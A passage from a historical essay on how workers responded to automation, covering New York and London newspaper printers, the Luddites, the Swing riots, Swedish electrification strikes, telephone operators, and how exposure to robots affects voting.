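An older rule worked the same way. When an advertisement or stock table arrived already set by an outside shop, printers had the right to set it again, and they often threw away the second version, which they called "bogus". According to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012), this cost the publishers $1.2 million a year. After the strike of 1962–63, the Herald Tribune's payroll alone rose by slightly more than that. In any one year, it was cheaper for publishers to pay for the waste than to fight about it.

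Economists have a way of describing such a deal. MaCurdy and Pencavel (1984), in *Testing Between Competing Models of Wage and Employment Determination in Unionized Markets*, modeled bargaining between small-town newspapers and ITU locals. If the union fixes only the wage, the employer hires printers until

MP(printers) / MP(machines) = w / R

where MP is the output from one more printer or one more machine, w is the wage and R the rental price of a machine. If the two sides bargain over jobs as well, the condition becomes

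MP(printers) / MP(machines) = (w − s) / R

where s is the total pay that members would together give up for one more job. The employer then keeps printers whose output does not cover their wage, and the contract needs rules to keep them busy. On this view bogus was part of the price of a deal that neither side could improve without hurting the other. The deal can still be a bad one for readers and advertisers, and for young people who would have liked a job.

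Parker argues that Big Six resisted because its members all shared one occupation. Such a union bears all the losses from automating that occupation, while a union covering a whole plant also has members who gain. This fits the New York newspapers well, since they dealt with ten separate unions. It fits the Linotype less well, although the ITU of 1888 still included pressmen and other trades that later split off. Barnett's explanation covers both waves more simply, because the Linotype needed printers and wire-service tape did not.

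### The 114-day strike

Publishers in most of the country pushed ahead with the machines sooner, and the ITU took part in 335 strikes and lockouts between 1945 and 1961. Large-scale conflict over the machines reached New York's papers only after their contracts expired on December 7, 1962. Big Six had authorized a strike by 2,003 votes to 47. At two the next morning it struck four papers that its president, Bertram Powers, thought could afford a strike, and the publishers of four others locked out their workers.

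The publishers wanted to set stock and financial tables from outside tape. They offered a raise of $9.20 a week, while the union was asking for $38 by the last night. Powers also wanted a shorter week and a single expiry date for all the newspaper unions' contracts. The contract of the Newspaper Guild, the reporters' union, expired five weeks before the others, so the Guild set the pattern that the printers had to follow. Automation was one of several causes, as in Hollywood, and the printers might well have struck without it.

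About 17,000 people were out of work for 114 days. The printers had generous strike pay because ITU members across the country voted to give up 3% of their earnings. In the settlement, the printers got an extra $12.63 a week and the common expiry date. Publishers could use outside tape for about two-thirds of the material they had hoped to set with it, but they could not lay anyone off because of it, and they had to share the savings. The settlement also cut hours, though Freeman (2021), in *Working-Class New York*, calls the cut a token one. Members first rejected the deal by 64 votes, and passed it only after the national union and the other newspaper unions stopped backing them.

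Four of the city's dailies closed within about four years of the strike. The writer Tom Wolfe, who worked at one of them, blames the union. The strike surely hastened the closures, because readers left and costs rose, but several of the papers were already weak and television was taking their advertising.

### Jobs for life

The union's control tightened after the strike. In 1965 the publishers agreed not to install any automated equipment without its approval, and to pay all their direct savings from outside tape into a union fund. Within months they regretted the veto, according to Time's *Another Blackout in New York*. The union defended it with "chapel meetings", gatherings of the printers in one composing room, during which work stopped. At the New York Times in 1970 these took up 17 hours of each day. A smaller paper, the Long Island Star-Journal, argued in 1967 that it would fail unless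 it could automate. The union refused and went on strike in March 1968, and the paper closed.

The veto had force only while the papers could not be published without printers. In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice to get into a trade show, where a salesman told him that a new photocomposing machine was good enough to make union printers irrelevant. The following spring, during another slowdown, the Daily News used such machines to set the paper without union printers. The other unions had old grudges against the printers and crossed their picket line. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* describes the Guild and the ITU breaking each other's strikes in Toronto and Albany in the 1960s.

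Big Six settled within three weeks. Under the eleven-year contract of July 1974, the Times and the News could automate without limit, ignore seniority when assigning work, and shrink the workforce by attrition. In return, every regular printer and full-time substitute got a lifetime job guarantee that would hold even if no later contract were signed. It covered 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times, according to *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Freeman puts the retirement bonus at $2,500, while Parker puts it at up to $15,000. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported, after years of rejecting or barely passing far smaller concessions.

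The union got surprisingly good terms for one that had just lost its leverage, perhaps partly because the guarantee would cost less than it appeared to. Most of the men who walked out in 1962 were in their forties, so by 1974 many were nearing retirement, and the cost would fall every year. In return, the publishers got eleven years of labor peace in the composing room. The Times set its last issue in hot metal on July 2, 1978, and retired 160 Linotypes.

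Dertouzos and Quinn (1985), in *Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets*, studied how American daily newspapers brought in the new technology. Where workers and employers had long-term relationships, displaced workers usually got some compensation. Whether they got it did not depend on how they were organized, and institutions affected only its form. If so, Big Six would have got some compensation without 26 years of vetoes and slowdowns. But a lifetime guarantee is an unusually good form of compensation, and the delay itself was worth a lot to printers who reached retirement in the meantime.

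The younger generation got nothing, much like the probationary dockworkers of 1960. With no new jobs to fill, Big Six could not replace members who left, and in 1986 the ITU merged into the larger Communications Workers of America. *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz, 2017) recounts that by the end of the century office workers were setting type at their own desks. A union that can claim control of the machines in a composing room has no practical way to do the same with machines that anybody can buy.

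### Two disputes in London

Britain's national newspapers, most of them around Fleet Street in London, were still setting type in hot metal in the late 1970s. The main typesetters' union, the National Graphical Association (NGA), insisted that only its members could do typesetting. If a journalist typed a story into a computer, an NGA member would have to type it again.

The owners of The Times and The Sunday Times challenged this openly. In April 1978 they told the unions they would stop publishing at the end of November unless they had agreements on new technology and on ending unofficial stoppages. The unions had seven months to prepare. Both papers shut down on December 1, 1978, and The Times did not reappear until November 13, 1979. The shutdown cost the owners around £40 million, and the NGA kept its monopoly on the keyboard. In 1981 the owners sold the papers to Rupert Murdoch's company,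 News International.

Murdoch's company avoided a public deadline. In 1985 it installed a computer typesetting system at its new printing plant in Wapping, east London, and told the unions that the plant was for a planned evening paper, the London Post. It recruited electricians from outside London to run the equipment, with help from officials of the electricians' union, and arranged for trucks to replace the railways that normally carried its papers.

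Talks about terms at Wapping failed, and about 5,500 print workers went on strike on January 24, 1986. News International dismissed them and produced its papers at Wapping without them that weekend. Most of its journalists moved to Wapping after the company offered them £2,000 more a year. Mass picketing lasted just over a year. On February 5, 1987, the unions gave up the strike. The dismissed workers got severance pay but not their jobs back.

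| Dispute | Workers learn of the plan | First mass action | Binding settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype, United States | 1886 | None against the machine | Local contracts, early 1890s |
| Tape and cold type, New York | 1948 at the latest | December 1962 | August 1948 (near-ban); July 1974 (free use) |
| The Times, London | April 1978 at the latest | December 1978 (a lockout) | November 1979 |
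| Wapping, London | Never announced; suspected in 1985 | January 1986 | February 1987 |

At Wapping, secrecy shortened the wait for mass action to a few months at most. When an employer announces a machine, workers can bargain, petition or refuse to install it while the employer still depends on the old equipment. The Wapping printers learned of the plan for certain within days of the new equipment's first use, and by then the company could publish without them. Their strike was fast and very large, but it had almost no effect on production.

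Union leaders had seen the plant and suspected its purpose, but they were not sure it could produce four national papers, and their members found that hard to believe. Laws passed since 1979 also restricted picketing and sympathy strikes, and a court seized the funds of SOGAT, the largest print union, within weeks of the strike's start. An employer could dismiss all its strikers without severance pay. News International might have won an open fight in 1986 too, but it would have had to install the system while its opponents could still stop the presses.

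The Daily News dispute supports this reading, because the News had not hidden its machines and its printers still lost their power to stop the paper. Both the News and Murdoch could publish without the union, though Murdoch relied on concealment at Wapping to reach that position. New York's printers got jobs for life while London's got severance pay, probably because the News and the New York Times still wanted an agreement and Murdoch no longer needed one.

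A notice rule like Canada's would have made the Wapping plan much harder to carry out, but British printers had no right to such notice. Over the next few years the other national papers also moved to having journalists type their copy directly, mostly by negotiating redundancy payments. Their printers had seen what happened at Wapping and settled without a fight on that scale.

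## What happens when legal routes close: the Luddites

The Yorkshire cloth finishers who smashed machines in 1812 had about twenty years' warning, while News International's printers had almost no warning of the plan that put them out of work. The finishers spent part of those years asking Parliament to enforce an old law against one of the machines. Parliament repealed the law in 1809, and less than three years later the finishers were breaking into workshops at night.

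They and two other groups, the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and the cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire, used the name of Ned Ludd. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) retells the story that Ludd was an apprentice knitter who took a hammer to his machine when told to adjust it. The three trades faced different machines that had arrived at different times, but their outbreaks all began within 13 months of each other.

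### Yorkshire's croppers

Woolen cloth comes off the loom with a surface fuzz called the nap. Croppers did the skilled work of cutting it smooth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds, according to Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004). According to a period description in Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*, an able cropper could earn "great wages", but most croppers were idle, and their unreliability led to the invention of the machines.

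Two machines threatened this work. The gig mill raised the nap so it was easier to cut, and the shearing frame cut it. Binfield notes that the frame needed less skill and experience than hand shears, though the finish was not as good. *Note 285.1* from Songs from the Age of Steam estimates that one early frame did the work of four croppers.

In 1791, 61 Leeds merchants publicly promised to support "the proposed Improvements in Cloth-Dressing" by every legal means. They also promised that if the machines made work scarce for a time, they would give preference to local men who had not opposed the machines (Modern History Sourcebook's *Letter from Leeds Cloth Merchants* reprints the text). Few employers in the later cases announced their plans this plainly. But the merchants did not name the machines, so 1791 may be the right starting date for gig mills but too early for shearing frames.

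The croppers had two laws on their side, an act of 1551 that banned gig mills and the Statute of Artificers, passed in the 1560s, which required a seven-year apprenticeship in the woolen trades. Neither did much to stop gig mills, which spread rapidly around 1800. Binfield reports sporadic attacks on gig mills and shearing frames, especially between 1799 and 1802. The authorities in Wiltshire took several months to put down the attacks of 1802. Croppers in Yorkshire and the West Country belonged to the same union and swore a secret oath to look after one another.

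Both sides then took the dispute to Parliament, which held inquiries in 1803 and 1806 and in the meantime suspended the old laws without repealing them. On March 4, 1806, William Wilberforce presented a petition from Yorkshire's small clothiers, who wanted new rules for a trade that machinery was changing (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). Ten days later, Lord Henry Petty told the Commons that the suspensions were temporary measures and "had not lessened the irritation" (Hansard). The Commons appointed a committee. The cloth workers of five counties sent Randle Jackson to argue their case, and they cared enough about public opinion to publish *The speech of Randle Jackson, esq* from a shorthand copy.

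The committee did not help the croppers. Its members were convinced that gig mills did the work as well as hand labor, so they saw no reason to enforce the ban on the mills, according to the economic history *The Industrial Revolution*. Shearing frames were a new invention and, strictly speaking, fell outside the inquiry.

The small clothiers feared instead that factories would turn them into wage workers. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) called their fears "wholly without foundation", at least for the present. Yorkshire clothiers had made about 341,000 pieces of cloth in 1792 and 466,000 in 1805, while the factories that worried them made at most 8,000 a year, under 2% of the 1805 total.

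That was a good reply to anyone who thought factories had already taken over, but it was weak evidence about the next twenty years, since any new method starts with a small share. The committee added that even if merchants had been planning to set up factories, Parliament should not necessarily have stopped them, because every man had a right to use his capital as he saw fit. Better evidence probably would not have helped the petitioners, because they had lost on this principle. The croppers, who wanted the law to restrict a machine, faced the same principle.

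Wilberforce, who had presented the clothiers' petition, was one of the three members who brought in the repeal bill in April 1809. It became law nine weeks later, on June 15. The *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809* repealed 32 old laws completely, among them the ban on gig mills. It also repealed parts of six others, including the apprenticeship rule for woolen workers and a 40-shilling fine for dressing cloth in the West Riding with metal-toothed tools.

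### From repeal to machine-breaking

The croppers reacted to the repeal by smashing shearing frames, even though no law had ever banned the machines. Randall argues that they did so because mill owners took the repeal to mean they no longer owed the croppers anything, and the croppers saw no point in talking to people who had stopped listening. The repeal also removed the apprenticeship rule, which had given the croppers at least an argument about who could run a frame.

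Frames spread slowly. Benjamin Gott had introduced them in Leeds by 1806, William Horsfall installed his in 1807, and William Cartwright and others followed from 1809. Randall thinks fear of retaliation held some owners back. After trade collapsed, small workshop owners, who still finished cloth by hand, could not match the price of machine-finished cloth and reluctantly bought frames as well.

In January 1812, magistrates in Leeds heard that croppers with blackened faces had met and resolved to smash the frames. On February 22, about 100 men broke frames in two places near Huddersfield, and their leader called the roll by number before they marched away. The attackers chose their targets with some care. They smashed a frame that James Brook had recently bought and taken apart out of fear, but left his hand shears alone.

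By early April, most of the small workshops had dismantled their frames or lost them. The large mills were much harder to attack. About 300 people wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury on April 9. Two nights later, between 130 and 150 attacked Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, which he had fortified and where soldiers slept. The defenders fired about 140 shots in 20 minutes, fatally wounded two of the attackers and kept the rest out (History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites*). On April 28, four men ambushed Horsfall on his way home from market and shot him. He died two days later. After that, the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons.

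The 1809 act was a binding law that dealt with the machines, so it ended the settlement lag about 18 years after the merchants' declaration. It gave the croppers nothing, and violent mass action followed in less than three years. The Pacific dockworkers also struck after their settlement, but that settlement had paid them, and the strike came almost eleven years later. The slump accounts for some of that difference, but workers who get nothing from a settlement also have little reason to wait.

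### Bargaining and frame-breaking in Nottinghamshire

The knitters of Nottinghamshire mostly worked in villages, on knitting frames they rented by the week. They owed the rent whether or not they had work. Merchants called hosiers supplied the orders and paid by the piece.

A well-made stocking came off the frame already shaped. On a wide frame, a knitter made a flat sheet of fabric, which someone else cut into stockings and sewed up the back. These "cut-ups" took much less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and to apprentices with little training, and the price of a proper stocking fell. Knitters also thought shoddy goods were ruining the trade's reputation. They believed a charter from Charles II banned such goods and allowed the destruction of frames that made them.

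Knitters had long made pantaloons on the wide frame without dispute, and they objected only when hosiers began using it for stockings early in the nineteenth century. A local newspaper reported in December 1811 that the knitters were not breaking frames "for being upon any new construction". Nobody announced the change, so the lag before the backlash can't be measured exactly, but it was perhaps ten years at most.

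Bargaining and machine-breaking overlapped, often in the same week. The table draws on Randall, except where the text below it cites another source.

| Date | Bargaining | Machine-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| February 1811 | None recorded | Knitters remove small parts from wide frames, which stops them without wrecking them |
| March 11 | Knitters march into Nottingham to put their case to the hosiers | A crowd breaks about 50 frames at Arnold later that day |
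| March 26 | Hosiers recommend paying the old prices for properly made stockings | Attacks continue into April and then stop for the summer |
| November | Hosiers improve the March prices, and some silk hosiers add sixpence a pair | Attacks spread into Derbyshire and Leicestershire, and a defender kills a Luddite at Bulwell |
| December | Hosiers offer to consider proposals if the violence stops | Attacks ease, then resume |
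| January 1812 | A declaration from "Ned Lud's Office" cites the charter | Luddites break almost 100 frames in a week |
| April to July | More than 10,000 people sign a petition to regulate the trade, and the Lords reject the bill | Only scattered attacks |

The knitters got their first price agreement 15 days after the attack at Arnold. It helped that the hosiers' valuable frames stood exposed in cottages all over the county. When some of the silk hosiers raised the prices they paid, the workers published a letter of thanks that listed the firms, so readers knew which frames to leave alone. At Bulwell, the attackers smashed the wide frames and spared the ordinary ones, though they also destroyed the owner's furniture.

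Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural ‘Task–scapes’ in 1812* treats machine-breaking as something workers did alongside negotiation and strikes. It was also a substitute for strikes. Binfield points out that the workshops were too scattered for a large strike, and Parliament's Combination Act of 1800 limited workers' right to organize.

The agreements failed because they were voluntary. A hosier who ignored the list could undersell everyone who honored it, and many did, particularly in the countryside. Frame-breaking could frighten one hosier at a time, but only a law could bind the whole trade, and in the spring of 1812 the knitters tried to get one. Gravener Henson, who led the campaign, wrote that they had only "Dr Smith's Disciples" to contend with, meaning followers of the economist Adam Smith. Enough of them sat in the House of Lords to defeat the bill in July,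 after it had already lost most of its content. Lord Sidmouth said he hoped nobody would bring such a principle to the House again.

Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters*, counted 151 Luddite incidents in the region up to February 1812, all but 27 of them in Nottinghamshire. Just under a quarter were arson, threatening letters and similar acts rather than machine-breaking. Roberts attributes the summer pause to most of the targeted hosiers having met the knitters' terms and to the nights being too short. The lack of darkness probably accounts for a few months of delay.

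### Lancashire's steam looms

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, and a Manchester factory soon tried a later version. Binfield writes that weavers destroyed two dozen of the looms in 1792, while Randall writes that the factory burned down in suspicious circumstances in 1791. Either way, the first response came six or seven years after the patent.

Twenty years of relative calm followed, mainly because the loom did not work well enough to be worth buying. The fire probably discouraged other buyers too, but Randall emphasizes the technical difficulties. By 1811 power looms could weave coarse calico at a profit, and large manufacturers began to install them in factories. Handloom weavers worked at home for piece rates that were already falling. The new looms lowered their pay further and threatened to end home weaving altogether.

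The weavers had petitioned and struck in 1808 without lasting success. Early in 1812, they tried and failed to negotiate limits on the looms with manufacturers. Threatening letters reached Stockport in February, and on March 20 a group of men tried to burn a power-loom factory there. On April 14, a crowd of more than 3,000 wrecked looms in the town in daylight. Six days later, the defenders of a mill at Middleton shot and killed five people. On April 24, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms, causing more than £6,000 in damage.

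Many of the same crowds also seized food. By one reading of Randall's figures, the five people who died at Middleton were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, though the figures also include cotton workers among the dead from the two days of fighting. So a good part of the crowd did not depend on weaving for a living.

The lags for the three trades depend heavily on the starting point.

| Trade and attack | Clock starts at | Lag |
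|---|---|---|
| Croppers, February 1812 | Leeds merchants' declaration, 1791 | 20 or 21 years |
| Croppers, February 1812 | Shearing frames appearing near Huddersfield, 1803 | 8 or 9 years |
| Croppers, February 1812 | Horsfall's shearing frames, 1807 | 4 or 5 years |
| Croppers, February 1812 | Repeal of the old laws, June 1809 | 2 years 8 months |
| Knitters, March 1811 | Wide frames used for stockings, early 1800s | About 10 years at most |
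| Weavers, 1791 or 1792 | Power loom patent, 1785 | 6 or 7 years |
| Weavers, April 1812 | Power loom becomes profitable, 1811 | About 1 year |

For the weavers, 1811 is the better starting date for the second outbreak, because the loom of 1785 did not work until long after it was invented. The starting date is harder to choose for the croppers. The merchants' declaration of 1791 is the closest thing to an announcement, but measuring a 20-year lag from it overlooks the attacks of 1799 to 1802 and several years of lobbying. If the Wiltshire attacks of 1802 count as mass action by the same trade, the lag is 11 years.

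### Soldiers, hangings and spies

The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, a force the Home Secretary called the largest ever used against a local disturbance. Randall reports that by May 1812 there may have been 35,000 soldiers across the three regions, counting local militia. General Maitland, who commanded the army in the north, marched 7,000 men through Manchester over three days to make an impression. Magistrates ran spies, and Randall thinks they probably tortured some suspects.

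Parliament also made frame-breaking a capital crime. Home Secretary Richard Ryder introduced the bill on February 14, 1812, and it became law on March 20. Frame-breaking was already punishable by 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords. George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk and an opponent of the Luddites, objected because his informants had told him they would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged.

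The 1812 act covered only stocking frames, lace frames and other machines of the knitting trade. By the time it passed, most of the violence had moved to places that used shearing frames and power looms, which it did not cover. Nottingham's courts tried their frame-breakers that March under the older law, because the offenses predated the act, and transported those they convicted. No judge seems to have passed a death sentence under the 1812 act. In December 1813, Parliament repealed it early (Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act*) and made transportation for life the maximum penalty, then restored the death penalty in 1817.

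Courts in the north did sentence people to hang, but under other laws. A special court at Lancaster passed eight death sentences in 1812, four of them for food riots. At York in January 1813, the authorities hanged the three men convicted of Horsfall's murder and, eight days later, 14 more. Most of the 14 had taken part in the attack on Rawfolds or in robberies.

The machine-breakers got some results. Yorkshire's small workshop owners did not put their frames back up that spring. The firm at Middleton announced it would stop using its power looms, reportedly because its insurers would not pay. Some hosiers raised their prices for a while. But no law or contract in any of the three regions limited the machines, and the large mills went on using them.

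### Why 1811 and 1812?

If machinery alone had determined when workers rioted, the three outbreaks would probably have come years apart, with the knitters rioting in the early 1800s, the croppers by about 1809 and the weavers in 1811 or 1812. Instead, all three came within 13 months, which suggests a shared cause.

The two obvious candidates are lost trade and poor harvests. From 1807, Britain's Orders in Council restricted trade with Napoleon's Europe, and in 1809 the United States retaliated by closing its ports to British ships. Yorkshire merchants heard in April 1812 that more than £1 million of cloth was lying unsold. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and Navickas gives an average wheat price of 126 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in May 1812, double the usual price of the 1790s. The knitters' main complaints, as Roberts points out, were not new in 1811, but hardship had made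 the conditions they complained about unbearable.

Later outbreaks fit this pattern. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, notes that England's major waves of machine-breaking coincided with slumps in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, the year of the Swing riots against threshing machines.

Binfield argues that machines were not the main cause of Luddism, since it ended without their removal. He says it stopped when the government withdrew the Orders in Council and used spies and soldiers, when food prices fell, and when employers made some concessions. His conclusion may be right, but the dates don't support this argument well. According to Randall, machine-breaking had largely ended in all three regions by the end of April 1812. Wheat prices were still at their peak in May, and the government did not withdraw the Orders until June. Soldiers and fortified mills explain the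 ending better, and they would have stopped the attacks whatever had caused them.

Randall puts more weight on the loss of legal protection. The croppers are his best case. An earlier episode in Nottingham also supports him, since knitters there threw frames into the street after Parliament rejected their petitions in 1778. But Wiltshire's cloth finishers attacked gig mills in 1802, when the ban was still law, though nobody was enforcing it. The Nottinghamshire knitters still hoped Parliament would help when they started breaking frames in 1811. They petitioned after the violence, and when the Lords rejected their bill in 1812, no new wave followed immediately, though frame-breaking revived in 1814 and again in 1816. Troops had filled the region by the time of the rejection, so it is a poor test of his argument.

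So workers can break machines while a legal route is open, and may not break them after it closes. The closing seems to have mainly affected the form of the protest. Luddite letters in Nottinghamshire often appealed to the hosiers' common interest with their workers, while those in Yorkshire were mostly threats, because the croppers had nobody left to persuade. The slump explains most of the timing. If trade had stayed good after 1809, rising output might have kept the croppers busy for some years while the frames spread, and they probably wouldn't have fought until the next depression.

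The protest also spread by example. Nottinghamshire delegates visited workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire in early 1812, and newspapers spread Ludd's name widely. Owners came to fear even for machines that had been in use for years. Navickas quotes the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, whose neighbors took down their threshing machines that April because of a rumor. Tomlinson did not think any farm worker in the area was out of a job. He kept his own machine running and sat up one night with a gun to guard his grain, but nobody came.

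## When exposure turns into protest, and when it does not

Matthew Tomlinson's threshing machine survived the alarm of 1812, but in the second half of 1830 English farm laborers and village craftsmen attacked 514 other threshing machines. They also set fires, looted, and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Every Luddite district had new machines and a slump at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from those districts alone how much of the violence the machines caused. The Swing riots allow a comparison because they reached many parishes that had the same bad year but not the same machines.

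### Threshing machines in 9,674 parishes

In winter, laborers threshed grain by hand, swinging a flail to separate it from its husks. The work could supply up to half their income in those months. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early versions were expensive and unreliable, but after 1810 the machines became cheaper and more farmers bought them. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and women and boys could run it.

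In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales and found that riots broke out in 26.1% of those with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6% of those without one. They located the machines by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830. Advertisements for farms often mentioned a threshing machine, and manufacturers sometimes listed their customers. The search produced 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, and they added machines described in the Board of Agriculture's surveys.

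The true effect of threshing machines on riots could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Something else, such as the type of farming, may have brought both machines and riots. Most of the machines also never appeared in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had appeared in the advertisements. Going by the published shares, about nine in ten rioting parishes had no recorded machine. Missing records explain some of this, but laborers also had other grievances, including low wages and the Poor Laws.

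Caprettini and Voth therefore needed something that put machines in some parishes and not others, for reasons unrelated to how angry the laborers were. Economists call this an instrument. They used the soil. Early threshing machines paid only on wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil grew more of it and bought more machines. If those parishes also rioted more, and soil affected riots only through the machines, then the machines caused the extra riots. The estimate divides one difference by another:

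riots per machine = (extra riots on light soil) / (extra machines on light soil) = 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4

Both differences are between a parish with no heavy soil and one with only heavy soil, after adjusting for population, occupations and distance from the first riots.

Nobody can test directly whether soil affected unrest only through machines. But parishes with light soil had no more unrest than others before 1830, and they were similar in population density, occupations and spending on poor relief. However, wheat districts may have suffered more from the poor harvest of 1830, an effect that would not show up in earlier decades.

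The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is probably too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so at that rate machines would account for 0.39 riots per parish, more than the actual average of 0.31. The correlation without the instrument is about 0.4 riots per machine, which would make machines responsible for only 8% of the unrest. That is very likely too low, because so many machines are missing from the records. It is fairly safe to say that threshing machines caused riots, but the number is uncertain.

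The lag is just as hard to measure. The riots came 44 years after Meikle's invention and about 20 years after the machines began to spread faster. Neither figure compares directly with the lags of printers or dockworkers, because farm laborers were not a skilled craft and had no union that read the trade press. A laborer probably learned of the threat when a machine arrived at a nearby farm. Two parishes that rioted in the same winter could therefore have lags of 25 years and two years, if one got its first machine in 1805 and the other in 1828.

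In 1830 all the parishes faced an unusually wet summer, a poor harvest, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. As with the Luddites, hard times seem to have determined when the riots happened, while the machines helped determine where. The example of other parishes also mattered, since parishes closer to Elham, the Kent village where the riots began in August, had more riots.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The laborers may still have slowed the spread of machines. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an early version of the study, reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The conclusions of the 2020 article omit this finding, so it deserves less weight than the rest.

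### Jobs nearby and land lost

A worker threatened by a machine can protest or leave. To see whether leaving reduced the rioting, Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers. In the nearer half, where laborers could look for work in a factory town, each machine was associated with about a third as many extra riots as in the farther half.

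Enclosure strengthened the link between machines and riots. Landowners had fenced off common land where laborers used to keep a cow or some sheep, which left many families with only their wages. Machines were associated with markedly more riots in districts that had enclosed more land by 1820.

These two results are weaker than the main one. The soil instrument does not work well on half the sample, so both results rest on plain correlations, and parishes near factory towns surely differed from remote ones in other ways. But the finding that other jobs mattered fits what happened in Sweden about 80 years later, when electric motors took over threshing and hardly anyone protested.

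### Strikes after electrification in Sweden

Between 1906 and 1916, the share of Swedish parishes on an electricity grid rose from less than 5% to more than 40%. A small electric motor cost less than an unskilled worker's yearly wage and could thresh, clean and crush grain on a farm or drive the machines in a workshop.

Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, studied strikes in 2,470 parishes in the four years after each of three grid surveys, made in 1906, 1911 and 1916. A growing factory town might have both sought electricity and had more strikes anyway, so they concentrated on 192 parishes that happened to lie between two large state power plants. These parishes got electricity early because the state wanted a line joining the plants. Before that, they did not have significantly more strikes than other parishes.

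After parishes were connected to electricity, strikes rose by about 11% and the number of strikers by about 42%. Judging by the strikers' demands, this was not a backlash. Strikes for higher pay rose by almost 10%, and strikes against pay cuts or layoffs by only about 3%. Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes in their data with the stated aim of blocking mechanization. Electricity had brought work, and the labor force in the connected parishes grew by about 11%. Workers in growing industries were in a good position to ask for more, especially from employers who had spent heavily on machinery and would lose money if it stood idle.

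A new technology can cause a lot of conflict without causing a backlash against it. A historian who counted every strike after power lines arrived would find a short lag between the two, but it would have almost nothing to do with automation.

The count of two strikes is probably a little low. Molinder and colleagues classified strikes by their stated cause, so workers who accepted a machine in return for money, as the Pacific dockworkers did, may be recorded as striking over pay. Swedish strike statistics also leave out violence, such as the smashing of a motor. But even if the real number were ten times higher, it would be small for a country that was then among the most strike-prone in the industrial world.

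### Trades that went quietly

Swedish farm laborers had the best reason to object to electricity because it replaced them directly, yet their strikes did not rise significantly. The growth of other work nearby probably explains more of this than their lack of a lasting national union before 1918. In the connected parishes, the share of people in agriculture fell by 2.3 percentage points while total employment grew. The laborers could also organize without such a union, since they had struck in several waves before 1918, usually over wages or conditions.

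Telephone operators seem never to have held a large strike against automatic exchanges, which connected calls without an operator. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, and the Bell System converted its last manual exchange in 1978. Operators were mostly young women who worked side by side at switchboards, and in 1919 about 8,000 of them shut down telephone service across New England in a strike over pay. But their union collapsed after a failed strike in 1923, when the Bell companies had only begun to convert.

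Caprettini and Voth mention operators and secretaries as examples of gradual change that affected a small part of the labor force. This is true of the country as a whole, but in any one city the change was abrupt, because an exchange could switch over in a single night. High turnover made it easier to manage. Suppose a third of the operators leave each year, and the company stops hiring permanent staff three years before the switch. Then

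(2/3)³ ≈ 30%

of the original operators are left to transfer or dismiss. On the Pacific docks, where the registered workforce shrank by about 2% a year, the same reduction would have taken 60 years. Turnover also weakens the will to fight, because a woman who expects to leave in two years loses little if the job disappears in five.

Secretaries and bookkeepers did not work together in large numbers, as people did at a telephone exchange or on a pier. Most offices employed a few of them, and computers took over their typing, filing and arithmetic in one office after another. No single employer decided to automate their work everywhere, so they had no common employer to strike against and no date to organize around.

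Small trades can resist when they have a clear target. *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how lamplighters in Verviers, Belgium, smashed the electric lamps when the town announced a switch to electric street lighting. They had one employer and one announced plan to oppose, and other towns were unlikely to need their skill for long. The article also describes the New York lamplighters who left 25,000 gaslights dark on April 24, 1907, as resisting electricity. It does not give the strikers' demands, so the strike may have been an ordinary pay dispute.

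The list of trades that did not protest must be much longer than this, because historians seldom write about protests that never happened. Any estimate of the typical lag has to correct for these missing cases.

### Robots and votes

Workers with no union and no shared workplace can still vote. Frey (2019), in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, argues that workers now use votes to resist automation as the Luddites, who had no political rights, used riots. Several studies have found that automation shifts votes, though mostly toward parties that say little about it.

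Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, looked at voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not simply use people's current jobs, since someone whom robots had already pushed out of a car plant might be serving coffee by then. Instead they estimated which jobs a person of that age, sex, education and region would probably have held before the robots came. They then combined three things:

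exposure = (chance of having held each job) × (how easily machines can do it), added up over all jobs, × (pace of robot adoption in that country and year)

Voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to choose a radical-right party than voters at the 25th, according to Bocconi University. That is a large difference, because average support for these parties was only about 5%.

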